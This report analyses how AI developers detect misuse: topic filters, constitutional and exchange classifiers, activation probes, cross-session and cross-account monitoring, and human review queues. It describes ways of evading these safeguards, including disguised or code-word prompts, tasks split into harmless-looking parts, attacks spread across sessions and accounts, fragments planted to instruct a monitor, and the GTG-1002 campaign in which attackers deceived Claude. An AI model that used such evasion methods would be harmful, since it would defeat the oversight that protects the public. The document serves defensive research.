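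The formula also gives the wrong answer if the developer's test of the reasoning monitor includes exchanges that the filter would have dropped. Suppose half of all harmful requests are plainly worded and half are disguised. The filter sends the monitor all the plain requests and 60% of the disguised ones, or 80% of the total. In a separate test on the full mix, the monitor catches all the plain requests and half of the disguised ones, or 75%. Multiplying the two rates gives 60%. But if the monitor catches the same share of each type when it runs after the filter, the system catches 65% of harmful requests, because plain requests make up a larger share of what reaches the monitor than they did in its test.

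When either of two safeguards can stop an attack alone, shared weaknesses let more attacks through. ChatGPT agent's training led it to respond safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. If the monitors caught 80.4% of the remaining unsafe responses, 2.4% of the prompts would succeed. That percentage would be higher if the model and the monitors shared weaknesses.

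### What OpenAI has changed since

By the time OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its two-stage system covered chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. The topic stage now combines several classifiers and passes an exchange to the reasoning monitor if any of them flags it. This should catch more harmful exchanges than a single filter, but it also passes on more harmless ones. For the reasoning monitor, OpenAI replaced the general reasoning model with one it had trained to apply safety policies.

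Some of the new classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can pause an answer before the user sees the harmful part. OpenAI first used them with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and it has to train them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. It limits the pausing system to higher-risk uses.

The strictness of the safeguards now depends partly on the model and the user. OpenAI released each GPT-5.6 model with safeguards matched to its capabilities. With Astra, accounts that look risky get a model that refuses more dual-use requests, and the cybersecurity monitors read more of the surrounding conversation. Vetted researchers can get help that the monitors would block for other users, except in the highest-risk categories.

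In OpenAI's offline tests, Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5, so more coverage does not mean that the final judge has become more accurate. The topic stage may save less in cybersecurity than in biology, because questions about software flaws are common in ordinary programming.

### Turning a written policy into a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the method behind Anthropic's best-known monitors. The developer starts with a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemistry, the list might forbid instructions for making a nerve agent and allow an explanation of how pesticides kill insects. A language model then writes example exchanges for the entries, and the developer trains a classifier on these examples, each labelled harmful or harmless.

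This method lets a developer add an entry and generate examples to prepare for a misuse that nobody has yet attempted. The allowed entries matter because a classifier that saw only forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. But invented conversations can differ from real ones, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers.

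The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer. The answer classifier checked the text as the model wrote it, so it could stop a response partway through. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its practical use.

It also had a weakness, because neither classifier could compare the question with the answer. An attacker could scatter a request among harmless material, or get the model to answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the question. These tricks tend to make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, one such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that degrade the answers less.

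Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then checks the answer alongside the prompt, in batches, as the model writes it. A reply about food flavourings may look harmless until it is read with a prompt that makes each flavouring a code word for a dangerous chemical. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because Anthropic used a larger model to check the answers.

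To reduce compute, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front that uses about a third as much and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one. With c1 = 1, c2 = 3 and f = 10%, the average compute is 1.3 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it, which matches the share Anthropic reports. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, mostly because Anthropic updated the larger classifier, which alone reduced compute threefold.

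Unlike OpenAI's topic filter, Anthropic's small classifier checks for signs of a jailbreak attempt. In principle, it can therefore let through a large amount of harmless biology that a topic filter would have to escalate.

### Reading the model's activations

In the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe takes the activations that the model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results. If a_t stands for the activations at token t (a word or part of a word), the score is:

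z_t = w · a_t + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful.

This calculation takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, Gemma 3 4B, would need about 8 billion.

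A probe that checks every token has many opportunities to raise a false alarm. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a block, a 2,000-token answer would have a 0.2% chance of being stopped. Anthropic therefore trains the probe on the average score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a block. In use, the probe keeps a running average, which takes less memory.

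Training raises another difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns to nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the shared opening, since the opening appears once with each label. Anthropic instead gives each position in the exchange its own weight in the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

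weight at t = e^(s_t) / (sum of e^(s) over all positions)

Here s_t is the averaged score at position t. Positions where the probe gives a high harm score count most. In the conversation about nerve agents, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score without much penalty. In a harmless conversation, a false alarm with a high score gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. The developer wants this because one false alarm is enough to end an answer.

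When the probe's score exceeds its threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange. The system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone, because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic and uses almost no compute itself, so the average compute is about 0.055 × c2. The earlier two-stage system used about 0.43 × c2, or eight times as much, which matches the reduction Anthropic reports.

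### How well Anthropic's versions held up

Anthropic paid red teamers to look for universal jailbreaks. A tester had to find one strategy that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against lists of topics that a good answer should cover. Under the grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the models also check whether an answer offers concrete steps and uses key terms correctly, and an incomplete answer can still count.

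Cunningham and colleagues treated an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

| | Prompt and answer classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage system | Final system with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
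| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| Computing cost of safeguards (first column = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The first column describes Anthropic's later implementation of the 2025 design, which refused far less traffic than the original's 0.38%. The final system uses much less compute than this implementation, but its refusal rate is only modestly lower and is higher than those of the two intermediate versions.

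Four attacks on the older design obtained answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. The testers estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, compared with thousands of hours in the 2025 paper. The only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions.

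The evidence that the final system is harder to break is encouraging but weak. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If each query had the same independent chance of success, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The rates also depend on how many unsuccessful queries the testers sent, a problem that Wang and colleagues warned about. The versions guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

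None of the bounty hunters found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similar experts might also do better against the final system.

Anthropic measured the final refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system would have refused one query in 2,000. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so it would have mistakenly refused at most 0.05% of queries.

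The refusal rate for scientists could be much higher than that average. If biology and chemistry questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, the system would refuse 5% of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did when both had the same refusal rate on general conversations.

### The limits of judging one exchange

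Better classifiers cannot solve the problem of dual-use questions, because the text may not show whether the user intends harm. If 999 researchers and one attacker send the same question about growing a virus, a monitor that reads only the question and answer has to treat all 1,000 alike. A convincing reason for asking adds little, since an attacker could give the same one as an honest researcher. Developers can use other evidence, such as a verified employer or an account's past behaviour, to decide which answers a user may see.

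Experts disagree about which content should be blocked. OpenAI acknowledged that its policy might conflict with some experts' assessments and could let some high-risk content through, but it considered excessive refusals more likely because it had written the policy cautiously. A test set labelled under that policy would not reveal a mistake in the policy.

Topic filters are particularly vulnerable to disguised content. If an attacker makes a question about toxins look like one about cooking, the filter may never send it to the reasoning monitor. Activation classifiers may help, because a model has to work out what a disguised question means before it can answer usefully, and its activations may reflect that meaning even when the wording hides it.

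A monitor that reads one exchange at a time will also miss a harmful project that a user has divided into harmless questions. OpenAI considered this risk low for ChatGPT agent because novices gained little from using it in a test of harmful biological knowledge. But each quiz in that test lasted 60 minutes, while OpenAI assumes in its threat model that an attacker would need weeks or months.

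## How monitoring detects misuse spread over many requests

A user can assemble something harmful over several weeks from answers that each look harmless. OpenAI reported in 2025 that people with false identities had used its models at every stage of applying for remote jobs. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that the fraudsters sent ordinary requests, such as for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Honest applicants send the same requests. The man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and the legality of fireworks in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb.

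Researchers call this method a decomposition attack. The attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and combines the answers himself.

To detect such a campaign, a company needs records that cover more than one exchange. A session's history shows how the conversation developed. An account's record adds earlier sessions and the flags they produced. If the attacker uses several accounts, the company also has to link them, for example through a shared payment card or device, or through similar behaviour. AISI's 2026 work on automated attacks also supports monitoring beyond single exchanges.

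### How much splitting a task helps

An attacker gains little from a guarded model if he could get the same answer from a free, unguarded one. Brown and colleagues therefore looked for questions that strong models refuse and weak models cannot answer. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to be harder and more dangerous. They kept a question only if several capable and compliant models gave the same answer, a Claude model refused it, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates met all three conditions, leaving 50 biology questions.

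In the test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, acted as the attacker. It split each question into parts, sent them to a stronger model and used the replies to choose an answer. Asked the questions directly, GPT-5 got 1.3% right because it refused nearly all of them. Using GPT-5's replies to the separate parts, the small model got 50.6% right. The best conventional jailbreak of GPT-5 reached 18.7%.

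The increase from 1.3% exaggerates how much GPT-5 helped. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, but the small model can at least guess, and it scored about 30% when it worked through the same steps without a stronger model. GPT-5 therefore added about 20 percentage points. Attackers with better open-weight models sometimes gained nothing. For example, Qwen3-235B scored 73% both with and without GPT-5's help.

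Splitting a harmful task into parts and putting each part in a separate session makes the attack more effective. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks, one involving phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) and the other an incendiary weapon. The attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when a single prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. A run counted as a success if it produced half the items on a checklist, so many successes were incomplete. For two models, splitting the task made no meaningful difference.

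### When repeated flags justify action

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer suspends accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests. In practice, a developer has to decide how many flagged requests justify a suspension.

Suppose an attacker makes 60 attempts and the monitor flags each with a probability of 5%. A legitimate scientist makes 1,000 requests, and the monitor flags each with a probability of 0.1%. If the flags are independent, the chance that an account with n requests gets at least k flags is:

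P(at least k flags) = 1 − Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k − 1

Here p is the probability of a flag on each request, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n.

| Flags needed before the company acts | Attackers caught | Scientists wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 63% |
| 2 | 81% | 26% |
| 3 | 58% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 2% |

No row in this table is very satisfactory. If the service has 10,000 such scientists and 10 such attackers, a threshold of three flags catches about six attackers and 800 scientists.

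Each of the scientist's requests is 50 times less likely to trigger a flag than each of the attacker's, but she makes so many that she can still expect one flag to his three. The company can correct for this by counting flags within a limited period. Suppose the attacker makes all his attempts in one week, while the scientist spreads her requests evenly over a year. A rule that requires two flags in the same week would still catch 81% of attackers but only about 1% of scientists. The attacker could avoid being caught by making one attempt a week, but his project would then take more than a year.

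A running risk score is a more flexible version of this rule:

new score = d × old score + points for the latest exchange

The developer sets d, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much time has passed, so that older flags count less. The developer can also give more points for serious signs of misuse than for mild ones. If the score halves every week and a mild flag adds one point, three mild flags on the same day produce a score of 3, which falls to 1.5 a week later.

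The calculations above assume that flags are independent, but real flags probably cluster by user. Requiring several flags protects an ecologist who is occasionally flagged by mistake, but does little for a virologist whose work may set off the same false alarm every morning.

### Rereading the conversation

A sequential monitor rereads the conversation as new messages arrive, so it can judge each message in light of earlier ones. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight monitors that work this way and built a collection of AI agent tasks split into parts. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) turned those tasks into 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, wrote the agent's messages and simulated the results of its tools. In another set, the researchers mixed harmless requests with the harmful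 ones.

The monitors gave messages suspicion scores from 1 to 10. The researchers compared how many harmful conversations each monitor caught when it flagged at most 10% of the harmless ones. They also checked whether the first flag came at a useful time, after the agent first committed to something harmful but before the action that completed the attacker's goal. The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

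| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another model call has picked out | 93% | 50% |
| User messages and tool results so far, with one of Chen's prompts | 94% | 14% |

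Reading the earlier messages clearly helps, but most of the badly timed flags came too early. Many were for preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had happened yet. An early flag is a serious fault if the system then stops an agent in the middle of legitimate work. It matters less if the company only watches the account more closely.

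What counts as a false alarm also depends on the monitor's purpose. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. With most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these versions. The researchers count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing wrong. But a company looking for persistent adversaries would want to know that the user had asked for something harmful.

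Rereading also takes a lot of computation. If the monitor reads the whole conversation after each of n messages, it processes n(n + 1)/2 messages in total. For a conversation of 100 messages, that is 5,050, compared with 100 if it reads each message once. Reusing stored computation reduces the work, but only if the earlier text stays in the same order.

These tests cannot predict performance on real traffic because a single model wrote all the conversations and nobody tried to evade the monitors. A false positive rate of 10% would also be far too high for a public chatbot. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were harmful, the best monitor in the table would flag 96 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision would be below 1%.

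### Keeping a record across sessions

An account may have hundreds of past sessions, so the developer has to choose what the monitor reads. The simplest option is to show it the most recent requests. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when many of an attacker's requests were harmful, but failed when the attacker sent enough innocent requests afterward that the monitor no longer saw the harmful ones.

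Their alternative was to store each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and have a language model judge the collection. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on individual parts of split-up questions, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the attack raised the 0.60 to 0.76. When it judged the collection of 30 requests instead, its AUC rose only to 0.79. Llama-3-70B, a larger model, improved more, from 0.71 to 0.86.

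Even so, at settings that caught 90% of harmful users, only 13 to 19% of the method's flags were correct. (The paper lists the remaining 81 to 87% as a false positive rate, but these figures are the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless users who were flagged.) Precision could be lower at a company with few attackers. However, it did not steadily decline when the researchers made harmful requests much rarer within each attacker's history.

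Giving a monitor more context can make it miss attacks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that judged each session separately, one that read every message from every session, and one that read only the 50 most significant messages. When the evidence was visible only across sessions, the first two caught about half as many attacks, while the third kept its detection rate. Azarafrooz, who works at the security company Intrinsec AI, attributes the second monitor's failure to the difficulty language models have in finding a few relevant details in a long text. The messages fitted within the model's input limit, so the monitor could read all of them. Reading sessions together also lets an attacker plant fragments in different sessions that combine into an instruction to the monitor.

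The experiment was small, with 54 scenarios in each of its two sets. Only 12 scenarios met the strict standard of being invisible within a single session. All the monitors used Claude models.

A deeper weakness of collecting suspicious messages is that the monitor must select them before it is clear how they fit together. If every part of an attack looks harmless, the important parts may never be collected. Isak and Dressman therefore recommend recording what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the user has seemed.

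In the Magnet system, experts first list the components that an attack requires. After each session, a language model checks the assistant's output and marks each component 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The system then combines these records, so a component stays at 1 once the user has obtained it in any session. Suppose an attack needs components A to E. If the user obtains A in one session, A and C in another, and D in a third, the user has three of the five. The system flags the account once the user has obtained a set fraction of the components. The count does not change if the user asks for A 20 more times or has a month of innocent conversations.

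On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. One that read the 20 messages most closely related to known attacks caught 72%, and Magnet caught 75%. Precision was about 95% for all three. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught about five more than the 20-message detector. Magnet's advantage was clearer in a test where the attacker filled their history with copies of one harmful session. With 25 copies, Magnet caught 66% of attacks and the 20-message detector caught 43%.

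The test was a weak check of Magnet's precision, because its harmless cases were ordinary chatbot conversations and failed attacks. A harder case would be a web developer who builds login pages and mailing software, and who might legitimately collect many of the components of a phishing attack. Counting failed attacks as harmless is also questionable, for the same reason as with refused requests. Magnet also can't detect an attack unless an expert has listed its components in advance.

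### Reviewing stored traffic

A company can also search its stored conversations days or weeks later. It can use slower, more expensive models because no customer is waiting for an answer, and it can look for patterns that nobody recognised at the time.

One approach is to group conversations across the whole service. Anthropic's Clio tool sorts millions of conversation excerpts into clusters so that coordinated abuse stands out. According to Brown and colleagues, Clio's developers have published no figures on how well it does this, and Clio was not designed to judge individual users.

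A language model can also summarise each session and then summarise the summaries. Suppose an account has 1,000 sessions of 2,000 words each, or two million words. Summaries of 100 words reduce this to 100,000 words. If the model then condenses each group of 50 summaries into 100 words, 2,000 words remain, which a reviewer can read in about ten minutes.

Isak and Dressman's argument against short lists of suspicious messages also applies to summaries, since the first summary may leave out a harmless-looking detail before its purpose becomes clear. Azarafrooz describes a related danger, in which a secret password appears in a summary as neutral prose, with no sign of where it came from. The company can reduce both risks by keeping the original conversations and having the model cite the sessions behind each statement in a summary.

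Judging how well any of these methods works requires reliable records of who the attackers were. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, simulated a chatbot company's traffic, including attackers, honest users and the incomplete labels a safety team would have. On a combined measure of precision and detection, a detector that looked at whole sessions scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels and 0.313 against the safety team's labels. The near-perfect score is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against real attackers, because it had learned from the same simulation. But the gap shows that a company could mistake a good detector for a bad one if it treats every account it has not banned as innocent.

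### Linking accounts

All these records become less useful if the attacker spreads his work over several accounts. Suppose the attacker divides 60 attempts equally among three accounts, and the company acts when an account gets three flags. The chance that at least one account reaches that threshold is about 21%. If the company knows that the accounts belong to the same person and adds up their flags, the chance returns to 58%.

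Linking accounts by mistake can be just as harmful. If ten of the scientists from the earlier example share a laboratory's internet connection and the company treats them as one user, the chance that they together collect at least three flags is more than 99%. A shared payment card is usually stronger evidence of a single user than a shared connection, but an employer may pay for a whole department with one card.

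Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes these methods in use against the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic accused them of distillation, which here means using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

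Anthropic saw the pattern when it compared accounts. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent their requests at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the connection harder to see. Anthropic traced the campaigns to the companies through IP addresses and other technical request data, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way.

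Even after the distillation was detected, closing accounts was slow to stop it because the companies had bought access through resellers, which replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

These are Anthropic's own findings, and the company does not report how many accounts it missed or linked by mistake. This case is also easier to detect than most because distillation requires enormous numbers of similar requests, while someone who wants to make a toxin might send 60 requests from three accounts, with different wording each time.

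Brown and colleagues argue that an attacker who switches accounts still has to find new payment details and pass any identity checks again, and that the switching itself may look unusual. Isak and Dressman consider payment details, devices, login credentials and internet addresses promising ways to link accounts, but they tested Magnet only on attackers who used one account. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) imitates attackers with several accounts by clearing an AI agent's conversation history between the parts of a task. The agent can still continue the work because the files and other changes it made earlier remain in its workspace. A company that can see this workspace may be able to link accounts that have nothing else in common.

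### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the espionage operation that the company disclosed in November 2025. According to Azarafrooz, the attackers convinced Claude over many sessions that it was carrying out authorised security tests. They also split the intrusions into steps that each looked harmless.

Lee reports that people intervened at only four to six points in the campaign, while the AI made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". No one can type that fast, so the speed would have shown a monitor that software was sending the requests. But many honest programmers also run automated agents, so a monitor could not have identified the attackers by speed alone. It would have needed to consider the speed together with what the agent was doing across its sessions.

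Anthropic identified and banned accounts involved in the operation. The bans could keep the group from using those accounts again, but the AI had already helped carry out intrusions.

Azarafrooz considers the case proof that a capable attacker can get around existing safeguards just by splitting up the work. That seems too strong, since the attackers also lied about their purpose, which may have mattered as much. Brown and colleagues say the bans show that a company can act against this kind of misuse by monitoring accounts. But they acknowledge that Anthropic did not explain how the attackers distributed their activity. If the attackers used only a few accounts, any one account's record might have been enough to reveal the campaign, but if they used hundreds, Anthropic would have had to link the accounts first.

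## How automated flags reach human reviewers

A flag is only a suspicion, whether it concerns one exchange or a group of linked accounts. Most flags at a large company are likely to be false alarms, and the company can't afford to have people read them all closely. It can instead use an escalation ladder, a series of reviews in which cheap automated steps close most cases and pass the rest to people with more time, knowledge or authority.

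### From flag to senior decision

Suppose a monitor has just blocked an answer to the man who wants to make a toxin. The table shows one way a company could handle his case. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | What the program or person sees | Time allowed | Who can overrule the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic closure | The flagged exchange and the monitor's score | Seconds | Staff who audit closed cases |
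| Second automated review | The whole conversation and the account's earlier flags | Minutes | A general reviewer |
| Ranking by severity | The suspected harm, its likelihood and whether the activity is continuing | Minutes | A supervisor |
| General reviewer | The conversation, the account's history and the company's policy | An hour if urgent, otherwise a day | A specialist, or whoever hears an appeal |
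| Subject specialist | The same record and the first reviewer's notes | A few hours if urgent | A senior manager |
| Senior decision | The specialist's assessment, legal advice and the possible actions | An hour if someone may be in danger | The company's leadership |

Automatic closure suits flags that a simple rule can explain, such as a repeat alarm about an exchange a reviewer has already cleared. But a program might also close the toxin maker's case because his latest question looks like a homework question. If the company keeps closed flags on his record, they can still count against him when more arrive.

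The second automated review can use a slower model and read more of the record, because the system has already withheld the answer.

The company should rank the remaining cases by expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity, rather than by the monitor's score alone. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one user wants to forge parking permits and a 2% chance that another wants to make a toxin. If the company gives the first harm 1 point and the second 1,000, the expected harm is 0.6 points in the first case and 20 in the second. Reviewers should see the toxin case first, even though that user is probably innocent. A case should also move up if the harm could happen soon, for example if an AI agent is already attacking a network.

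In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says that reviewers trained in its policies look at the flagged content, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a violation, or escalate it for more detailed human review. They have limited access to users' information and work under confidentiality rules. At least some of them can act without escalating a case. In a statement reported by Al-Sibai in Futurism, OpenAI wrote that a "small team trained on our usage policies" reviews users who plan to harm others and can ban accounts.

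A general reviewer may be unable to tell whether a question about growing a virus is part of a vaccine project. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI therefore included experts on biological threats in its human review. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, such as those where a user never mentions a target or a date.

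In that account, OpenAI does not say who makes the final decision or whether a manager can overrule a specialist. It also gives no figures for the number of reviewers, their review times or their error rates.

OpenAI's statements differ on whether a person sees every flag. In 2025 it wrote that automated review comes first and human review follows "when needed". In April 2026 it wrote that trained personnel assess an account or conversation when its systems flag it. *Transparency & content moderation*, which OpenAI updated six days later, says only that its team "may review" flagged content. If automated review closes most flags, its mistakes determine how many of the flagged attackers reach a human reviewer.

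Cases can also start with a complaint. OpenAI lets people report a shared chat and uses automated systems and trained experts to review the reports. These reports could reveal misuse that the monitors missed, but only if someone other than the attacker sees the conversation.

When Astra's misalignment monitor pauses a task because the model may be exceeding its instructions, people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the action before the task continues, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the task runs through the API, it stops. Asking the user makes sense when the model may have misunderstood him, but it wouldn't help if the user were the suspect. For Astra models running inside the company, OpenAI's monitoring pages staff who can stop the work, so urgent alarms don't wait in a queue.

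A case may also reveal a weakness that other people could exploit. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set up a separate team to reproduce newly discovered jailbreaks, confirm that the safeguards had missed them and fix the gap. Banning the toxin maker would not stop others from using a jailbreak he had already posted online, so the reviewer also needs to send the findings to this team.

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested part of this process by sending two days of red-team traffic through its automated and human review. Every red teamer active in that period entered the queue for high-risk cases, and staff reviewed and banned their accounts. This is encouraging evidence that the steps were connected. But OpenAI itself directed the traffic into review, so the test shows little about whether the company would have found the same people among its ordinary users. OpenAI doesn't report how long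 the bans took, whether the reviewers knew about the test, or how many innocent accounts they had to assess at the same time.

### The reviewers' workload

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Two monitors in sequence together catch 85.5% of the malicious conversations and wrongly pass on 0.001% of the harmless ones. The number of cases per day is then:

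100 × 0.855 + 99,999,900 × 0.00001 ≈ 1,086

About 1,000 of these cases, or 92%, are innocent. Reviewing all the cases at ten minutes each takes 181 hours, or the full working day of about 23 people. Covering weekends would take about 32 employees working five days a week, before allowing for holidays and training.

These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the workload depends on the false positive rate.

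| | False positive rate of 0.001% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cases per day | 86 | 86 |
| Innocent cases per day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of cases that are innocent | 92% | 99% |
| Hours of review per day | 181 | 1,681 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 23 | 210 |

Even 0.01% would be a low rate, since Anthropic's final system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. If the same share of these 100 million conversations led to a human review, the company would have 50,000 cases a day and need more than 1,000 reviewers. It would almost certainly have to close most cases automatically.

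If the false positive rate rises tenfold and the company keeps its 23 reviewers, they have about 66 seconds for each case. If they still spend ten minutes on each, they can read only 11% of the cases. If they review the oldest cases first, the wait would grow by about eight days every day. After a week, nearly two months could pass before anyone looked at the toxin maker's account.

Staffing is also tight at the original workload. Twenty-three people can handle 1,104 cases a day, only 18 more than arrive on average, so 200 extra cases on a single day would take about 11 days to clear. The company could hire more people than the average workload requires, or bring in staff from other work on busy days.

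An accurate second automated review reduces the workload considerably. If it closes 80% of the innocent cases and 5% of the malicious ones, 200 innocent and 81 malicious cases remain. Six reviewers could handle these, but about four more malicious conversations a day would escape human review.

Combining flags from the same account also saves reviewers time. If a virologist's routine work triggers ten flags, one reviewer can read them together and make a single decision.

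### How reviewers make mistakes

Human review adds its own errors to those of the monitors. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the malicious cases they receive and wrongly confirm 2% of the innocent ones. Of the 1,086 daily cases, they confirm 77 that are malicious and 20 that are innocent. The monitors catch 85.5% of the malicious conversations, but the company acts on only 77%.

With ten times as many false alarms and equally careful reviewers, the company would act against 200 innocent users and 77 malicious ones every day. Most of its actions would be mistakes, even though each reviewer judged 98% of innocent cases correctly.

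Reviewers would probably become less careful as false alarms multiplied, an effect called alert fatigue. If it lowered the share of malicious cases they recognise from 90% to 70%, the company would act on 60 of the original 100 malicious conversations instead of 77. A manager might not notice, because overall accuracy can stay high even when reviewers miss nearly every malicious case. When 92% of cases are innocent, a reviewer who dismisses every case unread is right 92% of the time.

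GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) examined reports on selected weapon systems that the US Defense Department tested between 2012 and 2017. In one test, the operators had a correct warning but no longer reacted to it because it was always "red", so better detection alone would not have helped.

In other tests, defenses failed at different points between detection and response. In several, the system logs recorded the attack but the operators did not read them, and one system had no documented procedure for reviewing its logs. Another red team rebooted a system, briefly preventing it from carrying out its mission. The operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed without explanation. In another test, the operators noticed the intruders and tried to block them, but the red team easily got around the block.

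GAO describes individual reports without counting how many systems had each problem, so these tests do not show how common such failures were. Weapons operators also have other jobs to do, while a company employs reviewers specifically to read flags, so a tired reviewer may be more likely to skim and dismiss each conversation than to ignore the queue altogether.

When the operators missed an attack, the weapons testers' red team told them about it to see how they would respond, which helped show where the defence had failed. Testers of a chatbot company could do the same by showing reviewers an account that the monitors missed. If the reviewers then dismiss it, the company needs to improve its reviews as well as its monitors.

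Reviewers can also trust a monitor too much. If they first see a score of 97% and the summary "user seeks help making a toxin", they may look for evidence of guilt. Suppose reviewers accept the monitor's flag without question in half of the 1,086 cases and judge the other half as carefully as before. They would then correctly confirm flags on 81 malicious cases instead of 77, but wrongly confirm flags on 510 innocent ones instead of 20.

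Showing the conversation before the score could reduce this deference. Scale AI takes a similar precaution by having its graders judge how harmful a request is before they see the model's response. However, a reviewer who knows that every case in the queue was flagged will still have some idea of what the monitor found. Mixing in a few unflagged conversations would give reviewers less reason to assume that any given case had been flagged.

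Even careful people may disagree, and the usual measure can hide how much. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 cases and each mark 100 as violations. They agree on 900 of the 1,000 cases, which sounds good. But if both mark the same 50 cases and each marks 50 others, they agree on only a third of the 150 cases that either considers a violation. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

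kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

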